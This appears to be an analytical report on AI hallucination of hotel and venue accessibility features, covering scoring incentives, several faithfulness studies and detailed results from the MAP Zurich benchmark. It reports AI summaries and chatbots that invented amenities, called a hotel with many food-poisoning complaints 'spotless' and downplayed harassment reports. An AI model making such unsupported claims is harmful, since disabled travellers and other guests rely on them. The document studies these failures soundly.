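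Of the ten widely used tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give that answer partial credit, but may still score it below a fairly good answer that contains a hallucination. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to favour the ones that guess.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. The expected score for answering is then

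*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. For the model that is 60% confident about the Alder's entrance, this gives the following results.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for a guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

(The paper lists the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The top row matches ordinary test scoring. A wheelchair user would presumably choose a row near the bottom, because arriving at a hotel they can't enter is far worse than having to phone ahead.

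The arithmetic is certain, but it is less certain that models guess because of it. The paper says only that optimising for these tests "may" foster hallucinations. It also reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model assigned to its answers closely matched how often they were right, and afterwards the match was worse. This shows that later training can damage a model's calibration, but it doesn't establish that the scoring rule was responsible.

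The incentive to guess also explains false claims better in some products than in others. If a traveller asks whether the Alder has a level entrance, the model has to answer or abstain, as in an exam. A model writing a listing can leave the entrance out, and nobody will mark the omission as wrong. Invented amenities in listings therefore need another explanation, and training on texts with extra details seems a better candidate.

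Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. A more capable model would still have no data on whether the Alder's entrance is level. It could only look for the answer elsewhere or detect that it is missing.

### Complaints that disappear from review summaries

Summaries of guest reviews raise a different problem, because the information they leave out is in the input. Reports in 2026 that Tripadvisor's AI summaries hid serious complaints came from a Which? investigation that Kate Pasola wrote up for the July/August issue of the organisation's travel magazine.

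In March 2026, the investigation found 102 mentions of food poisoning on Tripadvisor for the Riu Palace Santa Maria, a hotel in Cape Verde. The AI summary at the top of the hotel's page described its cleanliness as "spotless". When asked directly, Tripadvisor's chatbot, Ollie, called food poisoning "quite unlikely". RIU, the hotel's operator, told Which? that its hotels in Cape Verde follow the strictest international hygiene standards. At a hotel in Turkey, several reviewers reported sexual harassment by staff. The summary described the service as "friendly" and mentioned only lapses "noted by a few".

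Tripadvisor told Which? that its system identifies the most common themes in the past 12 months of reviews and treats all reviews equally, whatever their rating. Serious but relatively rare problems may therefore not become a dominant theme. In its full reply, reproduced in the Which? press release, the company rejected the premise of the investigation. It said the summaries don't replace individual reviews, and that it automatically withholds summaries from listings with warnings about incidents such as death, drugging or sexual assault.

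The rarity of a complaint explains why a summary might omit it, but not quite why the summary includes the word "spotless". To produce that word, the system also has to turn the majority's opinion into a statement about the hotel. Both steps are avoidable. Google's AI overview of the same hotel warned of potential illness, although it may have drawn on more than guest reviews.

Later accounts of the case claim more than the investigation found. OECD's *Tripadvisor AI Summaries Mislead Travelers, Downplay Serious Hotel Complaints*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the misinformation "has led to actual harm". Which? reported that guests fell ill, but it did not identify anyone who had booked because of a summary. The entry's text is labeled as AI-generated, so it may contain the same kind of unsupported claim it describes.

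Slanted summaries seem to influence travellers. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI hotel review summaries may make booking easier*, reports a randomised experiment in which positively slanted summaries raised people's expectations before a trip. In the same research, hotel ratings on the booking site Ctrip fell and became more varied after AI summaries appeared there.

Which? looked at hygiene and safety, not access, so applying its findings to access is an inference. But access complaints seem especially likely to be left out of summaries, because few reviewers need the features in question. Suppose the Alder has 500 reviews. Five are by wheelchair users who all report a step at the entrance, and 200 praise how easy the hotel is to reach. A summary of common themes might well mention "easy access". The five reviews are the best evidence about the entrance, but they make up only 1% of the total.

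The investigation also found that Ollie sometimes seemed to confuse one hotel with another. Tripadvisor said it was looking into cases where reviews did not match the intended property. If an assistant attributed another hotel's level entrance to the Alder, the claim would be unsupported even if the original description was accurate.

### Which explanations predict a false yes?

A false yes is the more familiar error, but most of these mechanisms can also produce a false no.

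| Mechanism | False yes if | False no if |
|---|---|---|
| Typical features fill a blank | similar hotels usually have the feature | similar hotels usually lack it |
| A label becomes specifics | the label is positive | the label is negative |
| The user's need becomes a fact | the user hopes for the feature | the user expects it to be missing |
| Training texts add details | the texts mostly describe what hotels have | the texts also describe what hotels lack |
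| A guess earns more than abstention | "yes" is the likelier answer | "no" is the likelier answer |
| Summaries keep only common themes | few reviewers report the problem | few reviewers mention the feature, and readers take its absence as a no |

The effect of guessing depends heavily on how common a feature is. Suppose that 80% of hotels like the Alder have a lift, 5% have a hearing loop, and a model has no other information about them. If it always gives the more likely answer, its answer is "yes" for every lift, which is false for 20% of the hotels. Its answer is "no" for every hearing loop, which is false for only 5%, but each false "no" hides a suitable hotel from someone who needs a loop.

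A model might instead say "yes" as often as the feature occurs. For lifts, it would then produce a false yes in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of cases and a false no in another 16%. Guessing alone therefore wouldn't create a general bias towards "yes", but the training text could. Hotels advertise what they have and seldom list what they lack, except in access guides, so a model trained on hotel text may overestimate how common most features are.

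Hearing loops are a useful test case because they are probably rare. If a model is filling gaps or guessing, it should deny the loop or leave it out when the field is blank. If models often claim there is a loop, mainly when the user mentions hearing aids, the user's need is the better explanation. The habit of adding attractive details is a more likely cause if they often make the claim whatever the user asks.

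The Alder's record is a stricter test because it lists the hearing loop as "no", which leaves no gap for a model to fill by guessing. A model that still writes "Reception has a hearing loop" must be doing something else, such as repeating the user's need, adding a detail it usually includes, or confusing the Alder with another hotel. Frequent contradictions of this kind would count against the popular idea that hallucination is mainly a response to missing information.

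The incentive to guess is compatible with the other explanations, since it helps explain why a model answers at all and they help explain which answer it gives. In an ordinary recommendation, the traveller asks for features they need and the model imitates text that promotes hotels, so the likely error is a false yes. A false no is more likely when someone asks a plain yes-or-no question about a feature that few hotels have.

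## How often do models add amenities when writing from a supplied record?

When researchers have the record a model wrote from, they can check every amenity in the text against it and count the additions. The most direct count comes from the booking platform CaleidoHotels. Di Meglio and colleagues found that one model had invented 4% of the features in its hotel descriptions, and another 1.2%. Because each description contains many features, the share of descriptions with at least one invented feature could be higher. The study didn't report accessibility features separately.

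### The CaleidoHotels experiment

Di Meglio and colleagues tested two open models from 2023, Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. They trained Mistral further on 100 items from the platform's main catalogue. They gave Mixtral no extra training but more detailed instructions. Each model then described 20 properties from outside the training set. The researchers repeated this five times because a model's output varies from run to run. Two of them compared the features in each record with the text by hand and noted anything invented.

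| Measure | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the record's features that the text included | 93% | 99.6% |
| Share of stated features that were correct | 96% | 98.8% |
| Share of stated features that were hallucinated | 4% | 1.2% |
| Average length | 277 words | 249 words |

The percentages of correct and hallucinated features add up to 100% for both models, so the researchers seem to have counted every error as a hallucination, whether the model invented a pool or misstated the number of rooms. Mistral also left out 7% of the features in the records. If it left out a lift, a wheelchair user might pass over a suitable hotel.

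The rates depend on what counts as a feature. One record lists a restaurant, which the model described as serving "delicious local and international cuisine, prepared with fresh ingredients". A checker might count two invented features there or none, depending on how strict the checker is.

The experiment also can't show why Mixtral did better, because the two models differed in size, extra training and instructions. Mixtral was told to be objective and use only the record, while Mistral was asked for a description that conveys emotion. Both were told to sell the hotel. Both models are also far weaker than those of late 2026, which may well invent less.

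### From one feature to a whole listing

A traveller reads a whole description, so the share of descriptions with at least one invented feature matters. If a description states *n* features and each has the same chance *h* of being invented, independently of the others, that share is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

| Features stated | At 1.2% per feature | At 4% per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 34% |
| 18 | 20% | 52% |
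| 30 | 30% | 71% |

One record that Di Meglio and colleagues print in full has 18 features, so the middle row may be closest to their descriptions.

Errors are probably not independent, because some records are sparser than others and leave a model more to make up. For Mixtral, the standard deviation across the 20 properties was 3.2 percentage points around a mean of only 1.2%. Since a rate can't be negative, this suggests that most properties had few or no inventions and a handful had many. For example, the same mean and spread would result if 12% of properties had an error rate of 9.7% and the rest had none. With 30 features each, only about 12% of listings would then contain an invention, instead of the 30% expected under independence, but each of those would contain about three. The same calculation for Mistral, whose standard deviation was 3.8 points, gives 48% instead of 71%.

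However, chance alone also produces some spread. If errors were independent and each description had 18 features, the standard deviation for single descriptions would be about 2.6 points for Mixtral and 4.6 for Mistral, not far from the observed values. For averages over five runs, it would be only 1.1 and 2.1 points, so the observed spread would be good evidence of clustering. The paper doesn't specify whether its standard deviations are for single descriptions or five-run averages.

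If 1.2% of features are invented, a listing with 30 features contains 0.36 invented features on average. At most 36% of such listings can therefore contain any, whether or not the inventions are independent of each other. At 4%, the average is 1.2, so every listing could contain one.

### Newer tests

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied hotel "highlights" at the search site trivago, which are short selling points that a model writes from a hotel's description. In the main test, 124 crowd workers checked 496 highlights against the descriptions, with two workers checking each highlight. They marked 58% as free of errors, while 20% contained information missing from the description, 19% presented something out of context and 7% contradicted the description. Some highlights had more than one kind of error.

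These figures are much higher than those from CaleidoHotels, but the two studies counted different things, and many of the crowd workers did poor work. Only 24% of them passed the attention checks, one of which paired a hotel in Dubai with a highlight about views across the Hudson River. trivago's experts re-examined 60 of the marked errors and found that 32 were not errors. The workers had apparently marked facts that they couldn't find quickly in a long description. If about half of the marks were wrong, perhaps a fifth of the highlights had a real error. This estimate is very rough because the experts looked at equal numbers of each error type, and rechecking marks can't reveal errors that the workers missed.

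The experts also judged how the 28 real errors might affect the company. They expected 13 to cause no complaints and 13 to cause complaints but no compensation claims. They thought only two were likely to lead to compensation claims or serious damage to its reputation. An invented roll-in shower would presumably fall into this last group.

The same researchers later released *HotelCheckSpan*, a larger resource for this kind of test (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2026). They had people mark the exact words in hotel summaries that were incorrect, misleading or impossible to check. Annotators who agreed that a summary contained an error could still disagree about which words were wrong, so a feature-by-feature error rate depends partly on who marks the errors.

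Models can also introduce errors into data they only have to present. *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* tested a travel agent program that had to show users a list of flights it had received. Over 200 trials, the errors included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows, all without warning. Asking the model for structured data instead of ordinary text made no overall difference. A model that can change a departure time while copying it could presumably change a door width too.

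Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gave 16 configurations of open models a brief of computed facts about a neighbourhood in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi. Each claim in their answers was labelled by source (the brief or the model's training) and correctness. Perez also planted a false premise that the brief refuted. Whether a model resisted it depended more on the model's family and generation than on its size, so a larger model isn't necessarily the remedy. The equivalent false premise for the Alder would be a guest writing "since you have a hearing loop" when the entry in the record is "no".

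### Are human writers more faithful?

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Realtor*, built a system that uses GPT-4o to write advertisements for Chicago homes from data on the property site Zillow. Prospective buyers preferred its advertisements to those of professional estate agents about 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues then checked whether invented details explained this preference.

They used GPT-4o to extract facts from each advertisement and compare them with the listing. Yang (2026), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a dissertation that includes the same work, names the facts. Price, living area and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms had to match exactly. The address and a list of "home insights", such as an open floor plan, needed only a rough match. The two scores are

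exact score = exact facts stated correctly ÷ exact facts mentioned,

rough score = sum of (rating from 0 to 10) ÷ 10 ÷ rough facts mentioned.

An advertisement that mentions the price, area and number of bedrooms but gets the area wrong has an exact score of 2 ÷ 3, or 67%.

The system scored higher than the estate agents on exact facts. Wu and colleagues show the scores only in a chart, so precise percentages are not available. Human checkers agreed with GPT-4o's ranking on exact facts but agreed less on rough facts, where they found the system and the agents comparable.

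Much of the agents' disadvantage came from vague wording. One advertisement described a home of 1,828 square feet as "nearly 2,000", which counted as an error. Wu and colleagues concede that calling this hallucination is debatable, although some buyers complained about such language. GPT-4o usually copied the exact figure. A version of the smaller GPT-4o-mini trained on agents' texts scored lower, apparently because it had learned to round as they did.

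The more serious limitation is that the exact score covers only four facts. An advertisement could include a nonexistent wheelchair ramp and still score 100%. The rough score could miss the ramp too, because the checker was told to accept a list of home insights if it got a significant subset of the true ones right. The experiment therefore shows that the agents were less exact about basic facts, but not that they invented more features. An agent may also have visited the home, so a feature missing from the Zillow data could still be real.

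Other parts of the system could encourage additions that the check would miss. A separate program predicts how strongly each selling point applies to a home, on a scale from 0 to 1, and was right about 69% of the time in testing. The system then adjusts that prediction to the buyer and passes a feature to GPT-4o if

*s* + *c*(*r* − *r*₀) ≥ 0.5,

where *s* is the predicted strength, *r* the importance the buyer gives the feature, *r*₀ a baseline and *c* the weight of personal preference. A feature with a strength of 0.4 would normally fail. If the buyer's preference adds 0.15, it passes. Most of these features are selling points such as a bright room, for which this seems harmless. But the initial feature list in Yang's dissertation also includes an elevator. In principle, a buyer's need for a lift could make the system more likely to advertise one.

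An older study, *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text* (Hashem, Wang and colleagues, 2023), has better evidence that human advertisements go beyond the record. It compared advertisements for homes in Melbourne with structured data about them. FactCC, an automatic consistency checker, gave the human texts a score of 48.5 out of 100. Three existing models trained on such texts scored between 48.5 and 52.7. Hashem and colleagues trained another model to distinguish faithful texts from unfaithful ones, and it scored 63.6. Its wording was less like the human advertisements, as expected if those contain many additions. The scores come from an old checker and aren't error rates, but they support the ranking.

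### Automatic scoring at Expedia

Matching features by hand is slow, which is why the CaleidoHotels test covered only 20 properties. Travel companies have tried to automate the work. Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, tested automatic faithfulness scoring at Expedia with four sets of texts:

| Source | Text written from it | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support conversations | general summaries | 97 |
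| Customer support conversations | summaries of one topic | 135 |
| Guest reviews | short summaries of one topic | 128 |
| Structured property data | headlines and descriptions | 108 |

Five language models and three versions of a smaller checking program scored each text from 1 (highly unfaithful) to 5 (highly faithful). Jing and colleagues assumed that the original texts were faithful and had GPT-4o make flawed copies by changing or adding a fact. One addition placed a holiday home near Trinity Church in New York, which the source didn't mention. Because the study measured how well the scorers found planted errors, it can't show how often Expedia's models made errors of their own.

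GPT-4 was the best scorer overall, but it penalized additions less than contradictions. In five-sentence summaries, the average score it gave fell from 4.90 to 3.23 when a fact was changed in one sentence, but only to 4.13 when a fact was added to one. The scoring guide partly explains this, because it allowed unverifiable information that didn't harm the reader's experience. Such a guide would be too lenient for accessibility claims, where an added "step-free entrance" can matter as much as a contradiction.

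Weaker models were unusable as judges. Claude 3 Haiku gave an average of 4.65 to summaries in which every sentence contradicted the source, while Llama 3.1 8B gave only 2.62 to faithful ones. All of these models are now old, but in the trivago study a year later, GPT-4o still marked far more errors than people did, often for nonsensical reasons, and o3-mini marked far fewer. *HotelQuEST* (2026) also uses a model as the judge, but asks it the stricter question of whether each statement about a hotel's location or amenities has explicit evidence in the supplied descriptions or reviews. That wording suits accessibility claims better than Expedia's, if the judge applies it correctly.

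### Why access features may have a different error rate

No published test appears to report a separate error rate for accessibility features in text written from a supplied record. CaleidoHotels' records had no heading for accessibility. Its rates of 1.2% and 4% are averages over mostly ordinary amenities, and an average can hide a high error rate for rare features. Suppose accessibility features make up 2% of the features mentioned and 30% of them are invented. If only 0.6% of the other features are invented, the overall rate is still about 1.2%.

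Ordinary amenities are also easier to get right than access features, because the record usually lists them and the model only has to copy them, while access fields are often blank. Suppose a record has 18 filled fields and five blank ones about access, and a model copies the 18 correctly but invents a roll-in shower. By CaleidoHotels' measure, it has hallucinated one of the 19 features it states, or about 5%. It has also filled one of the five blank fields, or 20%, which is the more useful figure for a guest who needs to know about the shower.

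Descriptions of access features often have to be exact as well. Rounding 1,828 square feet up to "nearly 2,000" is unlikely to harm a buyer. But similarly rounding a 73 cm bathroom door up to "nearly 80 cm" would hide that it is narrower than the 75 cm minimum Euan's Guide sets for a wheelchair-accessible bathroom. A checker who looks only for a mention of a wide door would miss this error.

The error rate for access could also be lower than average in ordinary listings, because a model writing under headings such as dining and recreation may seldom mention access. But the model has to address access when a wheelchair user asks which hotel has a level entrance, so even a separate error rate for access in listings might understate the risk in conversation.

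## How accurate are assistants about access at real places?

When asked about access at a real place, an assistant has to search the web or answer from memory. Armitage and colleagues checked such answers against separate reference data in their Zurich benchmark, MAP. With web search available, the eight commercial systems they tested gave fully correct answers to between 8% and 24% of questions about a named place. Between 9% and 28% of answers contradicted the reference data. Most of the rest were labelled "Unverified", which covers both answers where the system said it couldn't find out and claims that the reference data could not settle.

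### The Zurich reference data

MAP's reference data cover 4,514 places. Armitage and colleagues built the dataset with software that collected records from Google Places, the Ginto app, official websites, search results, reviews and photographs. The software compared names, coordinates, addresses and business types to find records of the same place, then merged those records. It kept separate entries for places that a visitor would treat as separate destinations, such as two departments in one local government building.

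An AI agent then compared the sources for each feature, considering their relevance, age and type and whether they agreed, and chose one value. Some values are yes or no, such as whether there is a lift. Others are measurements, such as the lift door's width in centimetres, or short texts, such as a description of the sign language support. Human reviewers filled some of the gaps by looking at websites, search results and images. The team recorded the sources and dates for each value and how it resolved conflicts, and it refreshes the data shortly before each scheduled round of tests.

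The paper describes no site visits by the team, although specialists have checked some of Ginto's entries. An answer that contradicts the reference is probably, but not certainly, false. If a museum has removed its ramp but still advertises it online, an assistant that correctly reports no ramp would count as wrong.

The data are much better on mobility than on anything else. Only 11.7% of places have evidence about a vision feature, 6.2% about a cognitive feature, and 4.4%, or roughly 200 places, about a hearing feature. Armitage and colleagues matched the test questions to this distribution to make them realistic. If the questions split in proportion to the coverage, about four in five concern mobility, and fewer than 40 of the 900 questions about named places concern hearing. The paper doesn't break down the results by disability, so they are mainly evidence about ramps, entrances and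 parking, and can't show how well an assistant answers a question about a hearing loop.

### Ten systems and two kinds of question

The eight commercial systems were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.6 Flash from Google, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI, and Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 from xAI. Armitage and colleagues also tested two models that anyone can download, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Each system answered every question once with web search and once without.

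The test has 900 *feature-check* questions about a named place and 600 *search-by-feature* questions, which ask for a recommendation.

All the systems received the same background instruction, which included the sentence "State accessibility features when they are directly supported by available evidence." A system without search has no evidence except its memory, so declining to answer is arguably what the instruction requires. A system that gave a definite answer without search was therefore taking a risk it had been instructed to avoid.

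A feature-check answer is labeled *Safe* if it is complete and every claim matches the reference, *Contradictory* if any claim conflicts with the reference, and *Unverified* in most other cases, including when it is too broad to settle the question. It is labeled *Not Useful* if the system gave no answer, refused, or wrote about a different place.

### Answers about a named place

Each cell gives the number of answers without search, then with search, out of 900.

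| System | Safe | Unverified | Contradictory | Not Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 → 69 | 898 → 742 | 1 → 85 | 0 → 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 → 85 | 900 → 730 | 0 → 85 | 0 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 146 → 141 | 634 → 602 | 100 → 134 | 20 → 23 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 210 → 213 | 345 → 432 | 340 → 251 | 5 → 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 → 167 | 898 → 643 | 0 → 88 | 2 → 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 243 → 183 | 548 → 581 | 107 → 128 | 2 → 8 |
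| Grok 4.3 | 12 → 185 | 873 → 561 | 14 → 151 | 1 → 3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 166 → 189 | 638 → 497 | 94 → 211 | 2 → 3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 47 → 4 | 766 → 895 | 82 → 1 | 5 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 8 → 8 | 890 → 891 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 |

Without search, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never committed to an answer. Of its 900 responses, 898 were Unverified, and the results for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.2 were similar. Gemini 3.6 Flash committed far more often, giving 210 Safe answers and 340 Contradictory ones without search. With search, its Contradictory answers fell to 251, but they still outnumbered its 213 Safe ones. The pattern also held on a separate set of 300 questions, where Gemini gave 91 Contradictory answers and 77 Safe ones with search.

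With search, five of the eight commercial systems gave more Safe answers and more Contradictory answers. Across all eight, Safe answers rose from 778 to 1,232 and Contradictory answers from 656 to 1,133. The systems gave definite answers much more often with search, but those answers were no more likely to be right.

Some systems didn't follow this pattern. Search reduced Gemini 3.6 Flash's contradictions by 89, so web pages seem to have corrected some of its guesses. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly worse with search on both the Safe and Contradictory counts. From memory, Terra gave 243 Safe and 107 Contradictory answers, a better balance than any commercial system achieved with search. Search may make results worse because systems write longer answers when they have web pages to draw on, and each extra claim adds a chance of conflict. It may also do so because online sources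 about access are often misleading. The published counts aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Terra's result doesn't show that it knows Zurich well, either. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, and a model that assumes a new public building has a lift will often be right. Armitage and colleagues don't report how a system that always answered "yes" would have scored. Without that baseline, readers will find it hard to tell whether Terra had information about a particular place or guessed correctly from the type of place.

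How bad these results are depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose, as in the scheme Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests, that a Safe answer earns 1 point, a Contradictory answer loses a set number of points, and any other answer scores 0. If a Contradictory answer loses 1 point, GPT-5.2 with search scores 79 and Gemini 3.6 Flash with search scores -38. If it loses 3 points, which corresponds to answering only when at least 75% confident, all eight commercial systems with search score below zero, worse than a system that never commits to an answer.

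This calculation is harsh on Contradictory answers, which may still contain the correct reply. It also leaves out the burden that constant caution puts on someone who has to phone every venue.

The open models probably don't belong in the comparison, because they received their search results from a different service and Qwen's answers were each limited to 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Gemma became far more cautious with search. Its contradictions fell from 82 to 1, but its Safe answers also fell from 47 to 4.

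### One wrong claim condemns an answer

The grader checked everything in an answer, including features the user hadn't mentioned. In one of the paper's worked examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the question correctly but added a statement about a wheelchair-accessible entrance that conflicted with the reference, so the grader marked the whole answer Contradictory. In another, the same model with search correctly stated that the accessible parking was 50 metres from the entrance, but it also described the place as partially accessible for people with visual impairments. The reference didn't cover that claim, so the grader marked the answer Unverified.

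This strictness makes sense for a traveller, because someone who asks about parking and reads that the entrance is accessible may well rely on both statements. But the share of Contradictory answers is not the share of false claims. If an answer makes six claims that can be checked against the reference, and each has a 5% chance of conflicting with it, the answer has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of being Contradictory, which is close to Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate with search. A system that answers in one sentence therefore has an advantage over one that describes the whole building, even if both are equally accurate per claim.

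Contradictory also doesn't distinguish a false yes from a false no, which is a greater weakness for anyone planning a visit. Gemini 3.6 Flash's 251 contradictions could be mostly invented ramps or mostly denials of ramps that exist. An invented ramp can leave a wheelchair user unable to get in, whereas a denied one may make them choose somewhere else. The distinction would also help explain the errors, since a model that repeats the user's needs as facts should produce mainly false yeses. Armitage and colleagues have the data to separate the two because they compared each claim with a recorded value.

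Vague answers caused a different problem. When asked about wheelchair-accessible seating, one system replied that the place had "wheelchair-accessible features". A human reviewer marked this as Unverified because the phrase could refer to the entrance. The label seems right, but a hurried reader could easily think the answer confirmed accessible seating.

### When the user asks for a recommendation

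Recommending a place is harder than describing one because the system also has to find a suitable place. Armitage and colleagues used six labels for recommendations.

| Label | Recommended places | Claims about access |
|---|---|---|
| Useful and Safe | all in the reference data | all relevant claims confirmed |
| Safe but Uninformative | all in the reference data | none that help with the request |
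| Useful but Unverified | at least one in the reference data | no contradiction, but the data can't settle every place or claim |
| Potentially Useful but Unverified | none that match the reference data | impossible to check |
| Useful but Potentially Unsafe | at least one in the reference data | some confirmed or unverified, at least one contradicted |
| Not Useful | none, or only places in the reference data | no relevant answer, or only contradicted claims with nothing safe to use |

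The results again give the number of answers without search, then with search, this time out of 600.

| System | Useful and Safe | Safe but Uninformative | Useful but Unverified | Potentially Useful but Unverified | Useful but Potentially Unsafe | Not Useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 → 99 | 28 → 19 | 4 → 52 | 40 → 117 | 0 → 19 | 513 → 294 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 → 73 | 42 → 31 | 22 → 92 | 126 → 105 | 1 → 22 | 394 → 277 |
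| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 93 → 89 | 5 → 6 | 57 → 64 | 212 → 87 | 40 → 44 | 193 → 310 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61 → 91 | 0 → 0 | 59 → 77 | 174 → 77 | 47 → 55 | 259 → 300 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 → 141 | 76 → 2 | 14 → 35 | 85 → 126 | 0 → 30 | 408 → 266 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 102 → 132 | 4 → 7 | 10 → 61 | 401 → 93 | 14 → 42 | 69 → 265 |
| Grok 4.3 | 20 → 121 | 7 → 11 | 0 → 59 | 143 → 227 | 1 → 17 | 429 → 165 |
| Grok 4.5 | 60 → 116 | 7 → 3 | 10 → 119 | 278 → 112 | 6 → 47 | 239 → 203 |
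| Gemma 4 26B | 26 → 20 | 0 → 55 | 23 → 16 | 229 → 128 | 7 → 1 | 315 → 380 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 8 → 8 | 6 → 7 | 4 → 3 | 123 → 31 | 3 → 0 | 456 → 551 |

(The paper's text credits Gemini 3.1 Pro with over 200 Useful and Safe answers with search, but its table has 89. The table is almost certainly right, since a chart caption in the same paper puts every commercial system below a quarter of 600.)

With search, the eight commercial systems gave a Useful and Safe recommendation for 12% to 24% of requests. Search increased the number of these recommendations for seven of the eight, with the largest increase for GPT-5.2, from 17 to 141. It also increased the number of Useful but Potentially Unsafe answers for all eight, from 109 in total to 276. As with named places, search gave users more help but also more contradicted claims.

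Many recommendations named places that the grader couldn't match to the reference data. GPT-5.6 Terra did this in 401 of its 600 answers without search, but in 93 with it. Some of those places may not exist, while others may have closed or may be real places in the next district, because the grader accepted only places of the requested type, in the requested area, with data on the requested feature. The drop with search suggests that Terra's memory of Zurich was unreliable, but it doesn't show how many of the places don't exist.

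Terra's Not Useful answers meanwhile rose from 69 to 265. Armitage and colleagues interpret the large number of Not Useful answers across the systems as a sign of caution. That fits answers that recommend nothing, but the label also covers recommendations whose access claims all conflict with the reference. Such a recommendation may waste someone's afternoon, far more than the minute lost to reading "I couldn't find a suitable cinema." Because these recommendations count as Not Useful, the Potentially Unsafe column understates how often a recommendation could mislead.

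### Who wrote the questions and graded the answers

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote the test questions, graded the answers and was one of the ten systems tested. Google also funded the research, and two of the six authors work at Google DeepMind.

Models tend to be lenient with their own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models grade answers against pass-or-fail criteria that a program could also verify. When an answer failed a criterion, some models were over 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if they had written it. The bias varied widely between models, and none of the 12 was a Gemini model. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested an older Gemini model, 2.5 Pro, and found that it gave its own output exceptionally high scores.

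The Zurich results show little sign of such a bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores for its own answers are unremarkable, and Gemini 3.6 Flash, a model from the same family, has the most contradictions of any system. Two human reviewers also graded 30 feature-check answers from each system, all written with search, and their counts can be compared with the automatic ones.

| System | Safe according to humans | Safe according to Gemini 3.1 Pro |
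|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 9 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 | 8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6 | 14 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4 | 4 |

The humans rated 12 of the two Grok models' answers Safe, while the automatic grader rated 25 Safe. For the other eight systems combined, the humans counted 47 and the grader 50. If the gap for Grok 4.3 held across the whole test, its count of Safe answers with search would fall from 185 to about 80. Thirty answers are too few to make that estimate reliable, but they are enough to doubt Grok 4.3's place near the top of the Safe column.

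Even where the totals match, the humans and the grader may have labelled different answers Safe. The comparison also combines Contradictory, Unverified and Not Useful into "Other", so it provides no check on the number of contradictions, the figure a disabled traveller would most want to trust.

The results have other limits. Armitage and colleagues ran each question once, at a low reasoning setting where the system had one, so models that improve with longer reasoning may have done worse than they could. The questions are in tidy American English, unlike the short and misspelled requests that people often type. Zurich may also make the systems look more accurate than they would in most places, because its detailed access app gives them more information to find.

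None of the ten systems is among the strongest available at the end of 2026, and no scores for newer systems appear to be public. The programme of the MAP Workshop in Porto on 25 October 2026 included time for results and for planning a 2027 edition. The public challenge's web page, MAP AI Benchmark's *Multimodal accessibility planning with AI models*, promises a leaderboard.

### Choosing the right photograph

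A photograph lets a visitor judge an entrance without relying on the assistant's description. MAP therefore includes a second test, with 300 requests for pictures, such as one of the signs at the Landesmuseum. For each request, the system received 20 images and had to pick the one that showed the right feature at the right place, or answer "None". It had no access to search. Some of the wrong images were chosen to mislead, such as those showing the same feature at another place.

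| System | Correct image | Right feature, wrong place | Other wrong image | "None" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 250 | 20 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 236 | 13 | 5 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 228 | 34 | 10 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 213 | 25 | 7 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 158 | 67 | 63 | 12 |
| Grok 4.5 | 138 | 13 | 2 | 147 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 130 | 12 | 3 | 155 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 105 | 37 | 6 | 152 |
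| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 7 | 0 | 198 |
| Grok 4.3 | 90 | 7 | 2 | 201 |

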